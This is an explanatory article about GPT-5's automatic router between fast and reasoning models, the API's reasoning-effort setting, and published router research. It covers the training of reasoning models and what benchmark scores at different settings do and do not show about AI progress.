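# GPT-5's automatic model router, reasoning effort and judgments about AI progress

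## Fast models, reasoning models and the model menu before August 2025

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, called a token, from the text so far. Earlier OpenAI models had separate names, and ChatGPT users picked among them from a menu. GPT-5 put a fast model and a slower, step-by-step model under a single name, and a component of ChatGPT called the router sent each message to one or the other. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question could therefore get answers from different models, and many people judged the pace of AI progress by the answer they happened to get. The two kinds of model had developed separately, and they differ in how they get from a question to an answer.

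### One problem, answered two ways

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Until 2024, much of the progress in language models came from pretraining bigger models on more data, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). After some further training to behave as an assistant, a pretrained model can answer a question straight away.

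A language model sometimes answers more accurately when it writes out its working first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The model had to work out how many apples the cafeteria then had. When the prompt contained a sample problem followed by only its answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the sample problem's working was added, with nothing else changed, the model wrote out its own working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the right answer.

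Written working improves a model's answers only if it contains real steps and comes before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra text helps simply by giving the model more computation to work with. They had models print a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and scores were about the same as without any working. Putting the working after the answer did not help either.

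The experiments also showed two limits of the method that are relevant to GPT-5. It helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets); smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working. Written-out reasoning therefore depends on what the model has already learned in training. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, the gain was tiny or negative. A system that reasons at length about every message therefore wastes a lot of effort, which is the basic case for a router.

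*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompts could improve a model's reasoning without a worked example. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, but did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

### Training a model to reason

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the model itself, which prompting does not. It is a later stage of training that rewards the model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem step by step. A reasoning model has gone through this training and writes out a long internal chain of steps before it answers.

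OpenAI has described its own method only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the core of it is simple enough to follow by hand. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward for a correct result (plus one for laying out the reasoning in the required format). Nobody grades the reasoning itself. The training then compares each attempt with its siblings:

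A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count only correctness, as 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes text like the first kind more probable and text like the second kind less so. If all 16 attempts are right, or all wrong, they tie with the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

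DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this on an already pretrained model. Accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts also grew much longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Because all of the gain came after pretraining, nobody can judge the quality of the pretraining from the final score alone.

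More inference-time compute, the computation used while answering a question, can also raise a model's score without further training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reported that accuracy rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each answer. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main fast model at the time, solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems at a single attempt, while o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI let o1 try each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, it reached 83%, and when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts, it reached 93%. The same o1 model produced all three results, so a reasoning model's score depends on how much compute is used to answer.

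Other developers took up the technique quickly; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its adoption as widespread.

### Two lines of models, and the disappointment of GPT-4.5

OpenAI did not replace its fast models with o1, because reasoning takes time and money and people did not always prefer the results. In OpenAI's own tests, human raters preferred o1-preview, the early version, by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks. The company therefore kept two lines of models. The GPT line included GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025), while the reasoning line included o1 (late 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), and o3 and o4-mini (both April 2025). Most came in several sizes or settings. Thurrott, a technology news site, counted six releases in 2024 alone: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o1-mini,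 o1 and o1 pro mode.

GPT-4.5 was the test of whether larger pretraining still paid. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the company described pretraining and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence" and presented the new model, its largest so far, as a step along the first. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that it showed scaling had not reached its limits, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI published these scores with it:

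| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Freelance software jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

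GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, the earlier non-reasoning model, on every benchmark in the table. It solved nearly four times as many problems as GPT-4o on the AIME math exam, but scored 50 percentage points below o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

Most commentators made the second comparison. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 fell short of reasoning models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI itself on several benchmarks, and that observers thought the gains from scale were slowing. Axios wrote of "diminishing returns". Later that year, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* called the release "widely seen as disappointing". It also quoted Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

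GPT-4.5 was also expensive, costing developers thirty times as much per word of input as GPT-4o. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "giant" and "expensive" and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". A shortage of chips forced OpenAI to stagger the release. In July the company withdrew the model from its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models.

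The table supports the conclusion that, by early 2025, larger pretraining had become a very expensive way to improve a model's mathematics, though it still broadened the model's knowledge. It doesn't support the stronger claim that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 also wasn't a clean test of scale, because OpenAI says it changed the architecture, optimization and later training as well.

### The menu, and the promise to remove it

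Two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, Altman had announced that the two lines would merge. In a post that Willison (2025) dates to 12 February 2025, Altman wrote, "We hate the model picker as much as you do". He said GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. OpenAI then wanted systems that "know when to think for a long time or not", and GPT-5 would be such a system. It would include o3, which OpenAI would stop offering separately. Free users would get unlimited chat at a "standard intelligence setting", Plus subscribers would get a higher setting, and Pro subscribers would get an even higher one.

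The menu got longer instead. In April, OpenAI released o3 as a separate model after all, along with o4-mini. By the end of July, Meredith (2025), in *Tech Matters*, a newspaper column for ordinary computer users, counted seven models available to Plus subscribers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, which was o4-mini with more reasoning effort.

The names gave users little help in telling the models apart. The "o" in "GPT-4o" stands for "omni", because the model handles images and sound as well as text, while the "o" in "o3" marks a reasoning model. Swarthmore College's *Demystifying the names of the ChatGPT models* (2025), a cheat sheet for its staff and students, warned readers not to confuse the two. Spyglass, a technology newsletter, pointed out that GPT-4o and o4-mini are completely different things despite their similar names. Higher numbers did not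 reliably mean newer models either. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5, and BGR's *What The Heck Is OpenAI Doing With Its ChatGPT Models?* asked which was better and why OpenAI had released them in that order. The newsletter writer Zvi published a guide, *OpenAI Model Differentiation 101*, which he expected to hold only until OpenAI changed everything again, "presumably with GPT-5".

The default was GPT-4o, a fast model. "Most people click into a conversation and use whatever model is already selected," Meredith wrote. This was a columnist's impression, but usage figures that Altman released in August supported it. One would expect people to leave the setting alone if they had to learn the difference between o4-mini and GPT-4o before asking about a recipe, especially since nothing in GPT-4o's reply would show them that another model might have done better. Price also mattered, because OpenAI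 reserved some models for paying subscribers.

So a large gap had opened between what the best available model could do and what most people had seen AI do. The gap predated reasoning models. In December 2023 Ethan Mollick, an American business professor who writes about AI, said that almost every hand went up when he asked audiences who had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost none did when he asked about GPT-4, which was then available only to subscribers. In the passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Mollick blamed OpenAI's decision to make the "bad" AI the free one, and thought it left most people unable to see why a minority found AI so important.

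Removing the menu could narrow that gap if the system chose well, but several users in *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about Altman's post, asked to keep manual selection. One objected that even simple automatic decisions, such as when to generate an image, often went wrong. The same user raised a problem few others seem to have noticed at the time: it would become hard to tell "which 'level of GPT-5' someone is using", and public discussion of the model would suffer. There was already a small precedent on Apple's devices, which could pass questions to GPT-4o. People without an account who reached a daily limit dropped to a basic mode that, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Reveals GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 Roadmap, Promises Simplified AI Experience* (2025), probably ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

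### What people expected of the name

Until then a new whole number in the GPT series had meant a much larger model. GPT-2 came out in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Transformer puts each step at roughly 100 times more pretraining compute. A third step of that size would have given GPT-5 about a million times the pretraining compute of GPT-2. People who had watched the earlier steps had reason to expect another such jump, and they had waited almost two and a half years for it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

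Altman's roadmap had changed the meaning of the number in GPT-5's name. It described GPT-5 as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology", which refers to packaging and does not commit OpenAI to a bigger model. The forum user who worried about levels also complained about this change, because it broke with how people had read the numbers from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5.

But OpenAI had also encouraged the older reading. In its GPT-4.5 announcement on 27 February 2025, it wrote that pretraining and reasoning "will complement each other" and that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning". A reader could fairly conclude that GPT-5 would be a very large pretrained model with reasoning added. The press also reported that OpenAI had originally intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5 but found it not good enough for the name. This raised expectations further, because the model that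 did get the name had presumably met the standard that GPT-4.5 missed.

On 6 August, the day before the launch, Altman told reporters that GPT-5 was "a significant step along the path to AGI". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. Two early testers said the model impressed them in coding, mathematics and science, but that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

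## What OpenAI released as GPT-5 and how the router chose a model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to five models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document that came out with them, lists two fast models, gpt-5-main and the smaller gpt-5-main-mini, and three reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. A sixth label, gpt-5-thinking-pro, stands for gpt-5-thinking running with extra computation. The company also named the earlier model that each one succeeds:

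| Earlier model | GPT-5 model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | fast |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | fast, smaller |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | reasoning |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | reasoning, smaller |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | reasoning, smallest |
| o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | reasoning, with extra computation |

"Successor" here describes a model's place in the product range. The table does not show that OpenAI built gpt-5-main from GPT-4o, or that gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking shared the same pretraining. It even lists gpt-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model, as the successor to GPT-4.1-nano, which did not reason. GPT-4.5 has no successor in the table, although OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), includes it among the models that GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT.

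In its safety tests, OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. A subscriber who had always used o3, and whose question now went to gpt-5-main, was therefore comparing o3 with the successor of GPT-4o. According to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), old chats started with o3 continued in GPT-5 Thinking. Chats started with o4-mini or o4-mini-high, also reasoning models, continued in plain GPT-5, where the router might pick the fast model.

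In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 referred to the whole system, while in the API it referred only to the reasoning model. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users assumed they had a single newly trained model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, claims that OpenAI's presentation deliberately blurs what counts as a model, because routing, safety training and reasoning options all became part of what the public calls GPT-5. The presentation does blur this, but the system card labels every part, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the blurring is deliberate.

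### Extra computation in the Pro setting

ChatGPT offered gpt-5-thinking-pro to Pro and Team subscribers as GPT-5 Pro. The model uses what OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute ("test-time" means "inference-time"). An ordinary reasoning model uses extra computation to produce a longer chain of steps, while parallel methods run several chains at once and then choose or combine the results. An early example was the o1 result in which OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

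Taking a majority vote over several attempts can make a model more accurate. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer is right about 78% of the time with three attempts and about 84% with five. Five attempts use five times the computation, but they run in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait five times as long. The gain shrinks when the attempts share a mistake, and if the model usually gives the same wrong answer, voting lowers accuracy.

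OpenAI has not described how many chains GPT-5 Pro runs or how it combines them. It reported that, on more than 1,000 real-world prompts, outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5 Thinking 67.8% of the time and GPT-5 Pro made 22% fewer major errors. OpenAI considered the two similar enough that it did not run separate safety tests on GPT-5 Pro. So if a Pro subscriber got better answers than a Plus subscriber, the difference came from more computation on the same model.

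### One message through ChatGPT

In August 2025, paid ChatGPT users had a short menu that included GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. Choosing GPT-5 Thinking sent a message straight to the thinking model, while messages sent under the default, GPT-5, went to the router.

OpenAI says the router takes four things into account: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent. It gives an example only of explicit intent, the phrase "think hard about this" in the prompt, and does not define the other three. A request to find a bug in a program might count as a different type of conversation from small talk, a problem with many dependent steps might count as more complex than a definition, and a question might need tools if answering it requires a web search. In the launch announcement, OpenAI tells paid users that typing a phrase like "think hard about this"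 will ensure that ChatGPT reasons, whereas its general description of the router lists explicit intent as only one of the four factors. Both can be true if the router gives the phrase enough weight.

The router then sent the message either to gpt-5-main, which began to answer almost at once, or to gpt-5-thinking, which first wrote a hidden chain of steps. According to Geekflare, a user who did not want to wait could press a button marked "Get a quick answer". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a September post reproduced by Willison (2025) that routing happens "on a per-message basis", so two successive replies in the same chat could come from different models. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

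Once an account reached its usage limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining messages until the limit reset. BGR noted that automatic switches to the thinking model did not count towards the separate limit on choosing GPT-5 Thinking by hand. The default option could use any of four models: gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and the mini version of each. The answer a person got depended on how they worded the question and how many messages they had recently sent.

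OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that the router would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whatever their difficulty and whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Its *Model Release Notes* for 3 October describe an update to the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI said now handled such conversations as well as the thinking model did. From then on, the router sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant for faster responses, unless the user had picked a reasoning model. The same distressed message could therefore have reached the fast model in August, the thinking model in late September and the fast model again in October.

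### The router's training and the gaps in OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it trains the router continuously and names three signals: when users switch models, how often people prefer a response, and measured correctness. Each signal is useful for training but incomplete.

A user who gets a poor answer and switches to GPT-5 Thinking gives OpenAI evidence that the router should have chosen the thinking model. But only paid accounts had the model menu at launch, and people switch for this reason only if they notice that the answer is poor. Preferences have another bias, because people can like an answer that is quick and well written but wrong. Correctness is the best guide for mathematics and for code that a program can run, but many questions people ask ChatGPT, such as whether a cover letter sounds too stiff, have no correct answer to check against. The signals will sometimes conflict, and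 OpenAI has not explained how it weighs them.

The launch documents also do not describe what kind of program the router is, how it weighs its four inputs, or how often it makes the wrong choice. They do not give its threshold for choosing the thinking model, or state whether that threshold depends on the user's subscription or on how busy OpenAI's computers are.

Experts outside OpenAI could only guess how its systems routed queries. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory studies model routing, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which could leave contradictions in the combined reply. He could not confirm this, and Turley's later account of routing message by message doesn't support it. William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, pointed out that because OpenAI's systems are closed,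 nobody outside the company can rule out that GPT-4 also used a router.

### Routing as a decision with a threshold

The problem that any such router has to solve is easier to describe than OpenAI's solution to it. It is a classification problem: the router must put each message into one of two classes, and it must do so before either model has answered. A sensible rule is to use the thinking model when

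Q_T(x) − Q_F(x) > p × C(x)

Here x is the message, Q_T(x) is the expected quality of the thinking model's answer, and Q_F(x) is that of the fast model's. C(x) is the extra delay and computation the thinking model would need, and p is the weight given to each unit of it. The left side is the expected gain from reasoning, which has to exceed the threshold on the right.

Suppose that quality is simply the chance of a correct answer and that the right side comes to 0.10 for every message. With invented figures, three messages might look like this:

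| Message | Fast model correct | Thinking model correct | Gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert five miles to kilometres | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | fast |
| A contest mathematics problem | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | thinking |
| A famous unsolved problem | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | fast |

The unsolved problem is by far the hardest, but the rule sends it to the fast model because reasoning would hardly help. A router that measured only difficulty would send it to the thinking model and waste the effort. OpenAI uses the word "complexity", which could describe either kind of router.

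Since the router has to estimate these quantities, it will make mistakes of two kinds. It can leave a message that needs reasoning with the fast model, or it can send a message that doesn't need reasoning to the thinking model. Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 200 need reasoning, and the same imperfect router at three settings (again with invented numbers):

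| Threshold | Sent to the thinking model | Needed reasoning but went to the fast model | Went to the thinking model needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Medium | 220 | 50 | 70 |
| Low | 450 | 10 | 260 |

Lowering the threshold here saves 100 answers but causes 250 unnecessary waits. Only a router that separates the two groups of messages more cleanly could reduce both kinds of mistake at once. The choice of threshold is partly commercial, because the company pays for the computation and the user has to wait for it.

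Users can easily see when the router makes them wait needlessly, but when it fails to use reasoning that would have helped, they see only a mediocre answer from GPT-5 and have no better one to compare it with. A high threshold for using reasoning therefore saves computation at some risk to the reputation of the whole system.

OpenAI can also move the threshold without retraining either model. On 8 August, the day after the launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI was adjusting "how the decision boundary works" so that people would get the right model more often (quoted in Willison, 2025). The decision boundary is the level of difficulty at which the router sends a message to the thinking model. Someone who repeated a test after the adjustment could therefore get a better answer.

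### Two published routers

Researchers outside OpenAI have published their own routers in full. These show how a program can estimate in advance how difficult a request is, and how much computation routing can save.

In *Self-Route*, He, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model. The fast model first writes a very brief plan for solving the problem, with no calculations or final answer. This takes about 70 to 170 tokens, compared with thousands for full reasoning. The router then uses a weighted sum of the fast model's internal values at the last token of the plan to estimate the probability that the fast model would answer correctly. If the probability is at or above a threshold, the fast model answers. Otherwise, the question goes to the reasoning model. This rule doesn't consider the reasoning model's chance of success, so it would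 send the unsolved problem above to the reasoning model.

To train the router, the team collected questions ranging from trivial to very hard and recorded how often the fast model got each one right. They then tested it on five sets of mathematics and science questions. One of the systems they used, Qwen3-8B, is a single open model that can answer with or without reasoning:

| Qwen3-8B | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Average of all five sets |
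|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 94.0%, 278 tokens | 23.3%, 5,059 tokens | 69.4%, 581 tokens |
| Always reasons | 96.5%, 2,050 tokens | 76.7%, 14,849 tokens | 84.5%, 2,851 tokens |
| Self-Route | 94.3%, 333 tokens | 76.7%, 13,858 tokens | 82.6%, 1,309 tokens |
| Same method, router trained only on school arithmetic | 94.1%, 312 tokens | 33.3%, 6,887 tokens | 71.9%, 1,032 tokens |

With the good router, the system used 54% fewer tokens than it did when reasoning on every question, and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Across the models in the study, the savings ranged from 30% to 55%. Nearly all of the savings came from easy questions. The router cut tokens by 84% on school arithmetic but by only 7% on contest mathematics, because almost every contest problem needed reasoning. A company whose users mostly ask easy questions could therefore save many tokens.

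The last row is the most useful one for understanding GPT-5. It uses the same model and routing method as the row above, and differs only in the questions used to train the router. This router was trained only on school arithmetic, which has few hard problems, so it learned poorly which problems the fast model can't solve. On a separate test, its decisions were right 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the well-trained router. Along with that five-point difference, the system's score fell 43 points on contest mathematics (13 problems in a contest of only 30) but hardly changed on school arithmetic. People who tested this system with hard questions would have concluded that the model was weak, while those who asked simple ones would have noticed nothing wrong.

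Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, chose among reasoning models of different strength, which is closer to the choice between a full GPT-5 model and its mini version. They also read the numbers inside a model, s1.1-32B, and found that its middle layers carried the most information about difficulty. One of their routers predicts a problem's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5 and sends the problem to the larger of two models if the prediction exceeds a threshold. The other predicts each model's chance of success and picks the weakest model whose chance is high enough. At a suitable threshold, this second router matched s1.1-32B, the strongest model in the group, with about two-thirds of the computation.

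It even scored slightly higher at some settings, which is possible because the strongest model failed a few problems that the weakest one solved. He and colleagues found something similar on a set of science questions, where one of their fast models got 90.9% right and the reasoning model paired with it got 83.1%. Routing everything to the thinking model would therefore not always give the best answers, even with unlimited computation.

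These savings can't be used to estimate OpenAI's, because both teams tested their routers on questions with known answers, mostly mathematical ones. ChatGPT's router also has to handle long conversations, requests for tools and questions of taste, which the published methods don't cover.

### The API, where developers set the effort themselves

Developers who called GPT-5 through the API bypassed the router. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the API offered three sizes, gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, all of them reasoning models. The system card calls these gpt-5-thinking and its mini and nano versions. In *GPT-5* (2025), Willison, who had used the models for two weeks before the launch, called the ChatGPT version "a weird hybrid" and found the API simpler.

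In place of the router, the API has a setting called reasoning effort, which for GPT-5 can be minimal, low, medium (the default) or high. It controls how long the model reasons before it answers, so the same model can behave almost like a fast model at minimal effort and reason at length at high effort. OpenAI advised developers to experiment with the setting, because extra effort helps some tasks far more than others. A separate setting, verbosity, controls the length of the visible answer.

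Reasoning effort also affected the price of an answer. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, and Willison pointed out that the hidden reasoning tokens counted as output. A 500-token answer cost half a cent on its own, but 5.5 cents if the model first wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

Setting the effort to minimal does not reproduce ChatGPT's fast model. OpenAI states that GPT-5 at minimal effort is a different model from the non-reasoning one in ChatGPT, and that it suits developers better. The fast model was available in the API under another name, gpt-5-chat-latest, at the same price per token. People who reported a result from "GPT-5" could therefore have been using any of the following:

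| Way of reaching GPT-5 at launch | What answered | What set the amount of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, default option | fast or thinking model, or a mini version after the limit | the router and OpenAI's settings |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5 Thinking | thinking model | OpenAI's settings |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5 Pro | thinking model with parallel computation | OpenAI's settings |
| API, gpt-5 | thinking model | the developer, with medium as the default |
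| API, gpt-5-chat-latest | fast model | no reasoning stage |

OpenAI's launch announcement reported scores for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. A note under the charts says that effort can vary in ChatGPT and that high is "the upper bound of what a user might experience". Even subscribers who chose GPT-5 Thinking could not be sure of getting the effort level used for the published scores.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own control in September 2025, letting users choose how long GPT-5 Thinking should reason. BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason* presented this as a further retreat from the plan for a system that would decide everything automatically. The ChatGPT levels, such as Standard and Extended, are not renamed versions of the API's levels, and OpenAI cautions that thinking time isn't directly comparable between models.

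### The plan for a single model

OpenAI presented the router as temporary. The system card and the launch announcement both say the company planned to integrate the parts into a single model "in the near future". Neither gives a reason, but an obvious advantage is that a single model could start on a problem and reason for longer if it turned out to be hard, while a separate router must judge the message before any work has begun. The brief plan in Self-Route is a small step in that direction.

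Some of the people Goldman interviewed expected routers to last. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, argued that it is hard to build one model that is best at everything, and that a company using several models can upgrade one part without retraining the whole system. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of TensorOpera, expected developers to alternate between two approaches, first connecting specialised models and then trying to combine them into one.

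Merging the models would not remove the need to choose how to answer each question. Qwen3-8B is a single model with two ways of answering, and Self-Route still had to choose between them for every question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* shows that by the autumn of 2026 one model, GPT-6 Sol, was used for four of the five thinking levels that ChatGPT offered with GPT-6, and users picked the level with a slider.

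## How much GPT-5's scores changed with reasoning effort

Developers could set GPT-5's reasoning effort to one of four levels in the API, so they could compare its answers to the same question at each level. OpenAI's launch scores came only from the highest level.

### The setting behind the headline scores

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, without using tools, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. According to the methodology note, both results were obtained at high reasoning effort, so they show the thinking model at its best. They don't measure gpt-5-main, the fast model that OpenAI expected to answer most questions.

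OpenAI also ran o3 at high effort, which makes its comparison with GPT-5 fairer. GPT-4o has no reasoning stage, so a gap between it and GPT-5 at high effort reflects both a newer model and a long period of reasoning. A ChatGPT user whose message went to the fast model got only the newer model.

One of the headline scores, 88.4% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, came from GPT-5 Pro, which used even more computation. OpenAI warned, however, that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free accounts.

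OpenAI calculated GPT-5's SWE-bench score using only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own systems. GPT-5 solved about 357 of them. Its score on the full set would have been between about 71% and 76%, depending on how it did on the other 23. That range matters when comparing GPT-5 with a model that scored within a point or two of it on all 500.

### One model at four settings

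The first independent measurement of all four levels came out on launch day, in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025). The benchmarking company had received early access from OpenAI. It ran eight tests at every effort level and combined the results into a single index:

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which test academic knowledge
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields
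- LiveCodeBench and SciCode, which test programming
- AIME
- IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over sets of documents about 100,000 tokens long

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Gain over the level below | Nearest older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 44 | | close to GPT-4.1 |
| Low | 64 | 20 | between DeepSeek R1 and o3 |
| Medium | 67 | 3 | close to o3 |
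| High | 68 | 1 | above all earlier models |

On these tests, the lowest and highest scores are 24 points apart, and raising reasoning effort from minimal to low accounts for 20 of those points.

GPT-5's gain over o3 was much smaller. If GPT-5 at low effort ranked below o3, then o3 scored at least 64, and GPT-5 at high effort led it by at most 4 points. Artificial Analysis wrote that the increase was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1. A developer who switched from o3 to GPT-5 would have seen a slight improvement on these tests at high effort, but a drop of 20 points or more at minimal effort, chosen for faster answers.

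Higher reasoning effort also cost more. GPT-5 generated 82 million tokens to complete the tests at high effort and 3.5 million at minimal effort, a 23-fold difference. At the launch price of $10 per million output tokens, those tokens cost about $820 and $35, respectively.

OpenAI also claimed at launch that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens in areas including visual reasoning, coding and graduate-level science. On the index, however, GPT-5 at high effort used 64% more tokens than o3, which used 50 million. These results can both be right because they come from different tests, and OpenAI made its claim below the methodology note without giving an effort level. GPT-5 may have been able to match o3 with fewer tokens or beat it with more, but it would be wrong to treat its highest score and largest token saving as results of the same setting.

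The score of 44 is for the API's minimal setting, not ChatGPT's fast model, and all the figures are from August 2025. The index has since changed its tests and scale, so GPT-5's score of 68 isn't comparable to a newer model's score on the current version.

### Each model against its predecessor

A like-for-like comparison sets a model beside another of the same kind, under the same reasoning setting and with the same tools. The system card's pairs of old and new models come close to this. The size of the improvement depended heavily on what OpenAI measured:

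| Measure | Fast models: GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | Reasoning models: o3 to gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims with a minor or major error, web search on | 26% lower rate | 65% lower rate |
| Responses with at least one major factual error, web search on | 44% fewer | 78% fewer |
| Correct answers on SimpleQA, no web search | 44% to 46% | 54% to 55% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, no web search | 52% to 47% | 46% to 40% |
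| Safe responses to jailbreak prompts about violence | 95.5% to 94.8% | 99.2% to 99.9% |

The first two rows come from prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access graded each response by extracting its factual claims and looking for errors. OpenAI also had people check the same claims independently, and these people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed.

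An agreement of 75% is low for a measurement that supports such large claims. Random grading errors would make the improvement from an old model to its successor look smaller. A grader that was more lenient towards one model's way of writing would be a bigger problem, and the agreement figure can't rule that out. The 78% reduction is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its exact size is uncertain.

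OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain "a factual error", and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 was thinking. These are rounded versions of the system card's 44% and 78%, which count only major errors. When every faulty claim is counted, the fast model's improvement over GPT-4o is only 26%.

The reasoning pair improved more than the fast pair on both measures. Because the fast model answered most messages, many people experienced the smaller improvement.

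Scores improved much less on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. The new reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered one percentage point more of the questions correctly than o3, and the new fast model, gpt-5-main, answered two points more than GPT-4o. The difference between the two GPT-5 models was larger, with gpt-5-thinking nine points ahead. Because o3 was also eight points ahead of gpt-5-main, an o3 user whose question went to the fast model could expect worse recall of facts than before.

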